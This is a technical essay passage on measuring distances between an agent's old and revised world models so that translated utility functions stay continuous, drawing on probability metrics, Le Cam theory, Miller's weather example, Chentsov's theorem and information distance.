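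A richer old model could rule this map out. If the old model also contains a thermometer that responds to warmth, the agent can consider switching on the light by hand. The thermometer doesn't move, so the two routes disagree and the error rises. The more causes and effects the old model gives the thing the agent values, the fewer other things can take its place. A richer model would still not rule out diamonds inside a perfect simulation, because everything the old model connects with diamonds has a counterpart there.

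Even with the right map, the error depends on $d_H$, which Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave unspecified because, they argue, the choice depends on the application. Two researchers may measure the distance between states by a weighted sum of squared differences over the same five variables, including gender and height. One who has no interest in gender can give it a weight of zero, and will then count a model as accurate even if it gets everyone's gender wrong. In the bound $c\alpha$, a weight of zero on something the agent values makes $c$ infinite, and a large weight on something it doesn't value makes $\alpha$ needlessly large. The weights therefore need to reflect what the agent values, or at least might value.

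## Distance derived from a class of utility functions

If a distance has to reflect what an agent might value, one can start with the values and work back to the distance. The first step is to choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of utility functions whose expected values should change little when the model changes little. The distance between two probability distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over the same outcomes is then

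$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big| \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\nu[f] \big|.$$

Probability theorists call this an integral probability metric. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes it as the largest difference in expectation found by "observing" both distributions through a function from the class. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality for any $\mathcal{F}$. It is also the smallest distance under which every function in the class is 1-Lipschitz.

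When the two distributions come from world models, the outcomes can be histories of actions and sensor readings, which both models share. Kosoy's predictive distance $d_\lambda$ has this form if one also takes the largest difference over all policies. For each $n$, its class contains the utility functions that depend only on the first $n$ steps and take values between 0 and $\lambda^n$.

### Bounded and Lipschitz utilities

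Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every utility function with values between 0 and 1. The function whose expected value differs most between $\mu$ and $\nu$ gives 1 to each outcome that is more probable under $\mu$ and 0 to the rest. That difference is the total probability by which $\mu$ exceeds $\nu$ on those outcomes, which is the total variation distance. For the two heater models' readings in a warm room, this function gives 1 to 20° and 0 to 15°. Its expected value is 0.8 under one model and 0.5 under the other, so the distance is 0.3.

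The same distance also limits the change in expected utility for utility functions outside the class. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) bounds this change by the total variation multiplied by the function's span, the gap between its highest and lowest values. If the agent assigns 100 to a reading of 20° and −100 to 15°, the span is 200, and its expected utility falls by $200 \times 0.3 = 60$.

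Now let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of some distance $\rho$ between outcomes. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) cites Kantorovich and Rubinstein's theorem that this class gives the Wasserstein distance. In the thermometer example, temperature itself is the function whose expected value differs most between the models. Its expected value falls from 19° to 17.5°, which gives the same distance of 1.5 as before.

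The formula also shows that the ground distance $\rho$, which has to be chosen first, limits how much the difference between two outcomes can matter to an agent. If one model is certain of outcome $x$ and the other of outcome $y$, then $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the largest amount by which any function in the class values $x$ and $y$ differently, and $\rho(x, y)$ limits that amount. Suppose a designer puts a carbon-12 diamond and a carbon-14 diamond at distance 0.1, and the agent concludes that the first is worth 1 and the second is worth nothing. That goal needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, so its guarantee is at least ten times weaker than the designer intended.

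Requiring functions to be both bounded and Lipschitz gives the Dudley metric, under which both of the changes that earlier separated total variation from Wasserstein distance are small. Certainty of 20° is close to certainty of 20.001° because no function in the class changes much over a thousandth of a degree. Moving a probability of $1/n$ from 0 to $n$ is a small change because no function in the class gives $n$ an enormous value. However, the guarantee covers fewer goals, since each utility function must meet both conditions.

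The Kullback-Leibler divergence can't equal the largest change in expected utility over any class of utility functions. Distances defined as such a largest change are called integral probability metrics. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, apart from a trivial case, total variation is the only one that is also a $\varphi$-divergence, meaning a measure computed from the ratio of two probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a $\varphi$-divergence, and so is the sum of its values in both directions, so making it symmetric doesn't help. Both can still give upper bounds on changes in expected utility.

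The class also affects whether an agent can estimate the distance from data. If a thermometer reports temperatures with unlimited precision, two sets of readings from the same room almost never share a value. The total variation distance between the two samples is then 1, however many readings they contain. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that sample estimates of the Wasserstein and Dudley distances do converge to the true distances under suitable conditions.

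Enlarging $\mathcal{F}$ protects more goals, but it can only increase the distance. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all measurable functions, any two different distributions are infinitely far apart, because one can multiply a function that distinguishes them by an arbitrarily large number. Every revision then counts as large, which is again one of the two uninformative extremes. A useful class must exclude some utility functions, and the first candidates for exclusion are the unbounded ones.

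### Small probabilities of enormous utilities

Suppose a revision moves a probability of $\varepsilon$ from an outcome worth 0 to one worth $1/\varepsilon^2$. The total variation distance between the models is $\varepsilon$, but the expected utility rises by $\varepsilon \times 1/\varepsilon^2 = 1/\varepsilon$. The increase is 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1000 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Smaller revisions can therefore have larger effects if the agent's utility function has no upper limit and such outcomes are available. But if utilities lie between 0 and 10,000, a revision of size 0.001 changes the expected utility by at most 10.

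One could keep the unbounded utility function and switch to a Wasserstein distance whose ground distance is the difference in utility. Continuity then holds because the revision has size $1/\varepsilon$ and no longer counts as small, but the agent's expected utility is exactly as volatile as before.

An agent that considers every computable hypothesis faces a worse version of this problem. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, studies an agent whose environment is an unknown function on the natural numbers. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. These probabilities may shrink as the programs that compute the functions get longer, but no faster than some computable function. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected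 utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output of the first $n$ programs on an untested input. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns the program that outputs each $B(n)$ into a hypothesis that fits all the data and has a utility of at least $B(n)$ in absolute value. The inverse of the hypothesis's probability is at most some computable function of $n$, so infinitely often the probability times the utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The expected utility is a sum with infinitely many terms of at least this size, so it can't converge.

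*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly and values sequences of perceptions. If its utility is computable and unbounded above, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility under a universal prior. Continuity therefore fails at every model with a finite expected utility. Mixing a universal prior into such a model with a weight of one in a trillion moves it by at most one in a trillion in total variation distance, but makes the expected utility infinite or undefined.

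De Blanc lists several possible solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function, but calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest. His method of translating utilities preserves such a bound, because averages of old utilities stay within the range of $U$.

A bound changes what the agent wants, though. Suppose a diamond maximiser values $n$ diamonds at $n/(n + 1000)$ instead of $n$. A million diamonds are then worth 0.999001 and a billion are worth 0.999999. The agent would choose a certain million over a gamble that gives it a billion with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise, although the unbounded maximiser would take the gamble. Anyone who thinks only the number of diamonds matters will see this as a distortion of the goal. The bound is easier to defend if it is part of the original goal than if the agent imposes it during a translation.

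If the utility function is bounded, expected utility is continuous with respect to total variation distance. For weaker distances, such as Wasserstein, the utility function must also be continuous. For example, if utility jumps from 0 to 1 at 20°, changing from certainty of 20° to certainty of 19.999° lowers expected utility from 1 to 0, although the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.001.

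*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves a positive result of this kind. In its model, AI programs design their successors, and the distribution of their fitness can converge to a single level $f^*$. When it does, and the average utility of programs with fitness $f$ is a bounded and continuous function of $f$, the expected utility converges to the average utility at $f^*$. Without these conditions, a small remaining chance of one catastrophic program can drive the expected utility to minus infinity.

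A discontinuous utility function can also leave an agent without a best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best. The utilities stay between 0 and 1, but the function is discontinuous. As $t$ grows, the history with a first press at step $t$ agrees with the history of endless waiting for more steps, yet its utility approaches 1 instead of 0. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the utility function to be continuous over histories. With finitely many actions and percepts, the space of histories is compact, so every continuous utility function is bounded.

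### A class with one member

Since a smaller class gives a more permissive distance, why not include only the agent's own utility function $U$? The distance between two models is then the difference between their expected utilities. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* studies distances of this sort between the states of one decision process, such as

$$d(s, s') = \max_a \big| Q^*(s, a) - Q^*(s', a) \big|,$$

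where $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $Q^*$ has a Lipschitz bound of 1 by definition. A stricter version takes the maximum over all policies as well, which gives every policy's values the same bound.

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro used 100 randomly generated processes, each with 200 states and five actions, to test how well such distances generalise. They kept the true values of some states and gave each remaining state the values of its nearest neighbour. The distance based on $Q^*$ predicted action values better than the bisimulation distance did, because bisimulation also separates states whose differences hardly affect the rewards.

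The value equivalence principle applies the same idea to whole models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the update that a planning agent uses to evaluate a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[ r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \big].$$

Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is any function of states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets. If the models have the same rewards and the policies together cover every action in every state, value equivalence means that the models' next-state distributions are at distance zero under the chosen class of functions.

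Adding functions to the set reduces the number of equivalent models. With ten states, two actions and known rewards, two policies are enough to test both actions in every state. The bound that Grimm and colleagues prove on the number of free dimensions then falls by 20 with each linearly independent function, and ten such functions leave only the true transition probabilities. They also prove that models that agree on a set of functions agree on all their weighted sums, so a designer who is unsure which of a few goals to use can include each one and cover every mixture of them.

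Value equivalence is an efficient principle for an agent with a fixed goal. In experiments that limited the complexity of the learned model, value-equivalent learning produced better policies than maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting transition probabilities. But a value-equivalent model can leave out information the agent would need if its values were later revised. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that give the correct value for every policy. An optimal policy for any such model is also optimal in the real environment, but the model may give arbitrary dynamics to features that don't affect those values. If a diamond maximiser ignores neutrons, its model may be very wrong about how carbon-14 behaves. The agent would then lack the facts it needed to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count.

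A distance built from the agent's own values is circular as a test of a translation, as is bisimulation with translated rewards. A wider class of utility functions avoids this problem. Suppose the old model assigns probability 0.9 to a reading of 20°, the new one assigns it 0.89, and the agent values that reading at 1 and a reading of 15° at 0. A perverse translation swaps the two values, so expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.11, a change of 0.79. If the distance is the difference in expected utility, it is also 0.79, and the translation meets a Lipschitz bound of 1. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all utility functions between 0 and 1, the distance is 0.01, and the same translation would need a Lipschitz constant of 79.

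The class therefore has to be fixed before the translation and must include goals that the agent doesn't have. Let $f$ be the agent's utility function over shared outcomes before a revision and $g$ the one after it. If $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, then

$$\big| \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\nu[g] \big| \;\le\; d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu) + \sup_x |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

The first term comes from the change in beliefs and the second from the change in values. With a distance derived from utility functions, the first term is small whenever the revision is small. Any large change in expected utility after a small revision must therefore come from the second term, as it does when the translation swaps the values.

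### Models with different observations

All of this assumes both models describe the same outcomes. An agent that gets a new camera no longer has the same observations, and de Blanc did not cover this case. Statisticians have a distance for models with different outcomes, provided the models share something else.

A statistical experiment consists of a set of possible observations and, for each value of an unknown parameter $\theta$, a probability distribution over them. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives the example of a physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14. The physicist can count how many atoms decay in two hours, or measure how long a million atoms take to decay. The first experiment produces a whole number and the second a length of time, so one can't directly compare their probabilities, but both depend on the same half-life.

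Lucien Le Cam's deficiency measures how well one experiment can imitate another:

$$\delta(\mathcal{P}_1, \mathcal{P}_2) = \inf_T \sup_\theta \big\| T P_{1,\theta} - P_{2,\theta} \big\|_{TV}.$$

$T$ is a rule, possibly random, that converts observations from the first experiment into observations of the kind the second produces, and it does not depend on $\theta$. The Le Cam distance is the larger of the deficiencies in the two directions, and it is a pseudometric.

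For example, let $\theta$ be whether a room is cold or warm. The old thermometer shows 20° with probability 0.1 in a cold room and 0.8 in a warm one, and otherwise shows 15°. A new sensor has a light that is on exactly when the room is warm. We can simulate the thermometer exactly from the light by recording 20° with probability 0.8 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off, so the deficiency in this direction is zero. In the other direction, the best rule reports "on" after every reading of 20° and with probability $1/11$ after a reading of 15°. This rule is wrong with probability $2/11$, or about 0.18, in either room, so the Le Cam distance is about 0.18.

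David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one experiment can imitate another perfectly if and only if it is at least as useful for every decision problem. Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some purpose. Le Cam's generalisation, as Mariucci sets it out, gives a number for every pair. For any loss function between 0 and 1 and any decision rule based on the second experiment, some rule based on the first has an expected loss at most $\delta(\mathcal{P}_1, \mathcal{P}_2)$ higher, for every $\theta$. This is the same class of functions that gives total variation, extended to agents that observe different things before they act.

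The two directions have different consequences for an agent. If it replaces its thermometer with the light, it loses nothing, since it can simulate the old readings and keep its old decision rule. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) recommends the one-way measure for transferring learned behaviour from a rich source, such as a simulator, to a noisier target. Simulating the target leaves the source intact, while forcing the two to look alike would destroy information that only the source has. The one-way measure also satisfies the triangle inequality, as *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes, so the total deficiency over a series of sensor replacements is at most the sum of the individual deficiencies.

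Exact deficiencies are hard to compute, but Mariucci collects bounds on them. If two experiments have the same possible observations, their Le Cam distance is at most the largest total variation over all values of $\theta$. For repeated independent readings, a related measure called the Hellinger distance grows no faster than the square root of the number of readings. If a revision lowers the thermometer's accuracy in a warm room from 0.8 to 0.79, adding up the errors over 100 readings gives a useless bound of 1, while the Hellinger distance gives 0.12.

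Applying this to world models requires something that can serve as $\theta$ in both. The agent's actions are an obvious choice because both models share them, but the Le Cam distance can then be zero between models under which the agent should act differently. Suppose one model gives a reading of 20° a probability of 0.8 after heating and 0.1 after waiting, while another gives it 0.2 and 0.9. Swapping the two readings turns each model into the other, so their distance is zero. Yet an agent that wants a reading of 20° should heat according to the first model and wait according to the second. Le Cam's guarantee doesn't cover this preference because its loss functions depend only on $\theta$ and the decision. If $\theta$ is the action, they can't assign a lower loss to a reading of 20°.

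Hidden states such as cold and warm would be a better index, but using them requires already knowing which states of the two models correspond, which is what de Blanc's map $\varphi$ was meant to find. The possible states of the underlying reality that both models describe would also work, if the agent could list them. Natural latents are more practical in some cases. If both models must determine the temperature of a gas, its possible values can serve as $\theta$, and the guarantee then covers every bounded goal that concerns temperature, but not goals that depend on anything else.

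## Whether a distance can avoid favouring one representation

The Le Cam distance needs a shared parameter, the Wasserstein distance needs a ground distance, and bisimulation needs labels. Someone has to choose these, and a different choice can turn a small revision into a large one. No useful distance is completely independent of how the models are written down.

### Invariance under every relabelling

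Let $X$ be a finite set of models, and suppose that a distance $d$ stays the same under every relabelling, meaning every permutation $\pi$ of $X$:

$$d(\pi(x), \pi(y)) = d(x, y).$$

For any two pairs of different models, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, some permutation sends $x$ to $x'$ and $y$ to $y'$, so full invariance requires $d(x, y) = d(x', y')$. All distinct models are therefore at the same distance $c$. For example, if three heater models assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to the room cooling, the first is as far from the second as from the third. This leaves only the two extreme distances. Every translation is continuous if $c$ is positive, and only constant ones are if $c$ is zero.

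The proof permutes whole models. Renaming the parts inside models is a weaker operation, and a distance can be invariant to it and still be informative. Suppose the distance between two models must stay the same when the sensor readings in both are renamed in the same way. By the same argument, a ground distance between readings must then put all of them equally far apart, so the Wasserstein distance becomes a multiple of total variation. Total variation doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are, but it still distinguishes small changes in probability from large ones.

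It also matters whether one renames the parts of both models or only one. Swapping the two hidden states in a single heater model should make no difference, but swapping the readings 15° and 20° in a single model does, because the model then predicts something else.

Counting shared properties doesn't get around the proof. Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if every possible class of objects counts as a property, any two different objects share the same number of properties. With eight objects there are 256 possible classes, and any two of the objects are both in exactly 64 of them. Some pairs of objects can therefore be more alike than others only if some properties count for more than others.

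### Miller's weather example

Philosophers of science encountered this problem when trying to define truthlikeness, the closeness of a false theory to the truth. Pavel Tichý proposed measuring it by counting the basic traits a theory gets wrong. In 1974 David Miller replied with an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out.

The weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is wrong only about the heat, while theory B is wrong about all three conditions. Miller defines two new conditions. The weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy, or neither. The conditions hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can describe everything that hot, rainy and windy can, and vice versa.

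| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theory B | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A makes one error and B makes three when we describe the weather using "hot", "rainy" and "windy", but A makes three errors and B makes one when we use "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". We can't dismiss the new conditions as artificial compounds on logical grounds, because we can also define the original conditions in terms of the new ones. For example, the weather is rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false.

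Each row can be read as a small world model, so the example matters for continuity. If an agent's utilities change by 0.3 when it moves from the first row to theory A, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 0.3 in the first language but only 0.1 in the second.

Other new conditions produce other reversals. Every permutation of the eight kinds of weather comes from some choice of three new conditions. To produce a given permutation, we let each new condition hold in a kind of weather exactly when the corresponding old condition holds in the kind to which the permutation sends that weather. There are 40,320 permutations, and only 48 preserve the number of conditions on which each pair differs. By the relabelling proof, a distance that stays the same under every such translation must put all eight kinds of weather equally far apart. Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and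 Miller's Weather Example*, work out exactly which permutations translations can produce in richer languages, with predicates and relations.

Miller gave a similar argument about numerical predictions. Suppose that a kitchen and a bedroom are both at 20°. Model X predicts 22° for both, and model Y predicts 21° for the kitchen and 19° for the bedroom, so Y is more accurate about each room. The house can also be described by two other quantities, $p = k - b$ and $q = 3k - 2b$, where $k$ and $b$ are the temperatures of the kitchen and the bedroom. X is off by 0 for $p$ and 2 for $q$, and Y is off by 2 and 5, so X is more accurate about each quantity. The temperatures can be defined just as simply from $p$ and $q$, since $k = q - 2p$ and $b = q - 3p$. Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* applies a variant of the argument to credences, the degrees of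 belief that an agent gives to propositions. The probabilities in a world model are numbers of this kind, so the argument applies to them too.

### Which grades of continuity depend on the variables

These reversals damage some forms of continuity more than others. Replacing $k$ and $b$ with $p$ and $q$ stretches or shrinks any difference by at most a fixed factor, so a translation with a Lipschitz bound in one pair of variables also has one in the other, with a different constant.

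A nonlinear change of variables can do more harm. For the heater agent that values lasting warmth, the value $1/p$ is not uniformly continuous in the cooling probability $p$. If an engineer writes the same models in terms of the expected time $\tau = 1/p$, the value is $\tau$, which has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Any change of variables that is continuous in both directions preserves pointwise continuity, but it may not preserve uniform continuity or Lipschitz bounds. The properties that protect an agent over many revisions therefore depend on how somebody chose to write the models.

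### Privileged variables

One reply to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" pick out real divisions in nature and "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" don't. David Lewis called the properties that correspond to such divisions natural. If there are natural properties, one can count errors in terms of them. But someone who doesn't know which properties are natural can't tell which theory is closer to the truth, even if they know some of the facts. Suppose an agent learns only that it is rainy, and compares theory A with "cold, dry and windy". In the first language, A makes one error fewer, whatever the other facts are. In the second language, A may make one error more.

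The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence, for instance about causes, could overcome this difficulty by indicating which properties are natural. The agent could then average the distances from the candidate languages, weighting each language by its probability. If the first weather language has probability $w$, theory A is at an average distance of $w + 3(1 - w)$ from the truth and theory B at $3w + (1 - w)$, so A is closer whenever $w$ is above one half. An average of distances is also a distance, so a continuity requirement could use it.

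Evidence alone can't supply the weights, however, as Titelbaum (2010) proves in *Not Enough There There*. For any body of evidence and two hypotheses with no logical connections between the three, Titelbaum constructs a language, with finitely many basic sentences, in which swapping certain predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. A rule that treats all predicates alike can therefore never favour one hypothesis over the other. To favour one, a rule must prefer some properties before any evidence arrives. But the evidence also leaves open several hypotheses about which properties are natural, so an agent would already need the list of natural properties to learn what is on it.

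Lewis also held that words tend to refer to natural properties, but Titelbaum gives an example in which trusting established vocabulary would mislead. A chemist in the late eighteenth century who wondered whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" belongs in the laws of nature would have chosen "phlogiston", the older word. Starting with a tentative list of natural properties and adjusting it until it agrees with one's judgments about evidence does not help either, because either the result depends on the initial list or the procedure itself favours some properties over others.

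This problem is less serious for an agent with a designer than for a theory of objective evidence, because the designer can supply the initial preference. Keeping that preference through a revision is harder. On one version of the view, the natural properties are those in the best fundamental physics, so when the agent revises its physics, it also changes the standard for measuring how large the revision is. For example, when the diamond maximiser moves from atoms to nuclei, a carbon-12 diamond and a carbon-14 diamond that were identical in the old basic terms differ in the new ones.

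### Denying that the languages are equivalent

Tichý and Graham Oddie instead reject a premise of Miller's argument. They deny that "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" express the same proposition. On their view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are next to it. The truth and theory A are neighbours in the first language, where they differ in one trait, but not in the second, where they differ in every trait. A correct translation would have to map neighbours to neighbours, so on this view at least one of the supposed translations must be wrong, and the distances no longer conflict.

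This reply preserves the distance within each language but makes it useless for comparing models in different languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic quantities, or with mass and momentum, and that the reply would make even these formulations hard to compare. De Blanc's agent needs a distance between its old and new models, which usually have different variables, so the reply fails for this agent.

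In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský defends Tichý with an analogy. If one person measures in metres and another in yards, they have to convert to one unit before comparing results, and nobody would demand that the number be the same in both units. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* makes this a rule by requiring every theory to be rewritten in the basic concepts of one system before anyone counts its errors. The rule is sensible, and ignoring it leads to absurdities. For example, "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan" each contain one error in their own language, yet they contradict each other.

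But the analogy fails on the disputed point, because converting metres to yards multiplies every length by the same factor and so preserves their order, while Miller's translation reverses the order. Even when both theories are stated in one language, someone still has to justify the choice of language.

According to Raclavský, Ilkka Niiniluoto granted that the argument refutes measures that count whole sentences, but thought that his own measure was safe because it compares predicates. Raclavský objects that one can construct similar examples for predicates.

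Unlike the philosophers' weather theories, an agent has a fixed set of actions and sensors. Suppose one of its actions heats the air and changes nothing else, turning theory A's weather into the true weather. This action changes one condition in the first language and three in the second. An agent could therefore prefer variables that its actions change one at a time. This preference is still a bias that precedes the evidence, as Titelbaum's result requires. An agent whose only action changed heat, rain and wind together would prefer the second language. But as long as the agent keeps the same body, the bias stays the same when the agent rewrites its model.

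The predictive and bisimulation distances don't count variables, so they stay the same if we describe the hidden weather using "Minnesotan" instead of "rainy". But the labels can still cause Miller's problem. If the agent's display has three lights and the ground distance counts how many differ, the result depends on whether the second light stands for "rainy" or "Minnesotan".

### Chentsov's theorem

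Requiring invariance only under rewritings that preserve all the relevant information in the data can single out a distance. A statistic is a quantity computed from the data. It is sufficient for a family of probability distributions if, once its value is known, the rest of the data gives no further information about which distribution produced them. Suppose a thermometer gives ten independent readings, each with the same unknown probability of showing 20°. The number of 20° readings is then sufficient, because every order with the same number is equally likely, whatever the probability is.

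The Fisher metric measures the length of a small change in a distribution. If the probability $P_x$ of each outcome $x$ changes by $v_x$, the squared length is

$$\sum_x \frac{v_x^2}{P_x}.$$

The distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path from one to the other. If the path may pass through any distribution on the same finite set of outcomes, this distance is $2 \arccos \sum_x \sqrt{P_x Q_x}$. In a warm room, the old heater model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two readings, and the new model assigns 0.5 to each. The distance between these distributions is 0.64, out of a maximum of $\pi$.

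*Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) explains that replacing the data with a statistic never increases the Fisher metric, and that a sufficient statistic leaves it unchanged. The Fisher metric is a Riemannian metric, which means it derives lengths from an inner product on small changes. According to the original version of Chentsov's theorem, as stated by Dowty in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017), it is the only Riemannian metric, up to a multiplicative constant, that is defined for all families with finite data spaces and invariant under all sufficient statistics.

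The theorem rules out the ordinary straight-line distance, as an example shows. Suppose the display adds a red or blue dot, at random, to every reading of 20°. The dot carries no information, but it splits one outcome into two. The straight-line distance between the two heater distributions then falls from 0.42 to 0.37, while the Fisher distance remains 0.64.

The formula can be derived in three steps. First, if all $n$ outcomes are equally likely, relabelling them must not change the length, so the squared length must be a multiple of $\sum_x v_x^2$. Second, splitting every outcome into the same number of equal parts must not change the length either, so the multiple must be proportional to $n$. Third, any distribution with rational probabilities becomes uniform after suitable splitting. For the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, splitting the first outcome into four equal parts gives five outcomes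 of probability 0.2. A change of $(v, -v)$ then becomes four changes of $v/4$ and one of $-v$, whose squares add up to $1.25 v^2$. Multiplying by $n = 5$ gives $6.25 v^2$, which equals $v^2/0.8 + v^2/0.2$. Continuity extends the formula to irrational probabilities.

Relabelling symmetry thus helps determine a useful distance when applied to outcomes, although it made the distance between whole models uninformative. This useful distance is also unique up to a multiplicative constant, which is harmless because multiplying all distances by 5 only divides every Lipschitz constant by 5.

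Chentsov's theorem compares only Riemannian metrics, so it gives no reason to prefer the Fisher distance to total variation, which is also invariant under sufficient statistics but doesn't come from an inner product. On a fixed finite set of outcomes, the same translations are continuous under both distances, but some have a Lipschitz bound under only one. For example, if a revision raises the probability of a 25° reading from zero to one in a million, the total variation distance is 0.000001 and the Fisher distance is 0.002. Values that vary with the square root of that probability have a Lipschitz bound under the Fisher distance but not under total variation. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that Chentsov defined the metric only where every probability is positive, since the formula divides by the probabilities. The path from zero in the example still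 has a finite length.

The theorem also concerns a rule that assigns a metric to each of many families at once. Dowty points out that its extensions to infinite data spaces leave open whether a single family might have some other natural metric of its own. To narrow this gap, he proves a version for exponential families, a large class that includes models of coin tosses and bell curves. This version assumes invariance only under certain standard sufficient statistics and under independent repetition of the experiment.

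The Fisher distance also requires every distribution in the family to assign probabilities to the same possible data, so it can compare models with different hidden states only through their observables. Like other predictive distances, it puts models that make the same predictions at distance zero.

Even with shared observables, someone must decide what counts as one observation. One example is the room that cools with probability $p$ at each step. If an observation is a single step, revising $p$ from 0.02 to 0.01 is a change of 0.08, and a room that never cools is a further 0.20 away. If an observation is the whole time until the room cools, the same revision is a change of 0.70, and the room that never cools is infinitely far away. The estimates 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are then each about 2.3 from the next and no longer converge, so the agent that values warmth by its duration no longer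 has values that grow without limit while its models converge. Both distances are the same whether one writes the models in terms of $p$ or $1/p$.

The Fisher distance also depends on the number of observations. With $n$ independent observations, the squared length is $n$ times as large as with one, so the distance along a family of coins grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Over an infinite future, the distance is infinite unless later observations get less weight, as they do in $d_\lambda$.

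Finally, the Fisher distance, like total variation, is unaffected by changes of scale, so certainty of 20° and certainty of 20.001° are at the maximum distance of $\pi$. An agent that considers these predictions nearly the same needs a ground distance to express this, and then the choice of scale matters again.

### Algorithmic information distance

A different kind of universality comes from the theory of computation. One can write any finite world model as a string of bits. Let $K(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the string $y$ when given $x$. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, study

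$$E_1(x, y) = \max\{K(y \mid x),\, K(x \mid y)\}.$$

They show that, up to a logarithmic term, this is also the length of the shortest single program that converts each string into the other.

One of their examples is a photograph and its negative. Every pixel differs, so a distance that counts differing pixels is at its maximum, but a very short program turns one picture into the other. Miller's translation is similar, because a short program can rewrite any weather report in the other language.

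Bennett and colleagues prove that $E_1$ is at most a constant larger than every other distance in a wide class. A distance $D$ belongs to the class if it is a metric, if a computer can approximate it from above, and if

$$\sum_{y \ne x} 2^{-D(x, y)} < 1$$

for every $x$. The last condition, which they call normalisation, allows fewer than $2^d$ strings within distance $d$ of any given string. They add it to exclude the distance that puts all distinct strings at 1. So if any distance in the class finds two models similar, $E_1$ does too, apart from the constant.

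This result is nearly useless for continuity, because distinct strings are always at least one bit apart, which makes every translation uniformly continuous. Normalisation excludes the most obvious distance of this kind, but it doesn't allow an infinite sequence of distinct models to approach a limit. For example, the predictions of coins with probabilities of heads of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on approach those of a fair coin. But only finitely many strings lie within any given distance of the fair coin's model, so the information distance from that model tends to infinity.

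A Lipschitz bound still constrains utilities to some extent. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.01, a revision that takes 20 bits to describe could change a utility by at most 0.2. But description length is defined only up to an additive constant that depends on the programming language, and that constant may be larger than 20 bits. It would hardly matter for strings a million bits apart, but it matters here because the continuity requirement is about small distances.

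*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a relative version that divides the information distance by the length of the shortest description of the more complex object, giving a value between 0 and 1. If two models each need a million bits to describe and 100 bits to convert between them, they are 0.0001 apart. This allows small distances, but only between complex models. Each model still has a positive distance to its nearest neighbour, so every translation remains pointwise continuous, though no longer uniformly so. Irrelevant detail also shrinks the distance. Adding the same million unrelated bits to both models in this example halves it. No program can compute the distance exactly, so in practice people approximate it with ordinary data compression.

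### When the representation is part of the values

Most attempts to remove dependence on representation assume that the representation contains no values. A philosopher who works with reinforcement learning models argues that this is false for humans. The argument concerns the state space, the coarse division of options and outcomes that a person uses to plan.

One example is a woman who grew up observing Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?" The two questions can lead to different meals, even with the same tastes and the same food in the kitchen. The philosopher concludes that she is ambivalent, since part of her old values survives in how she divides up her options.

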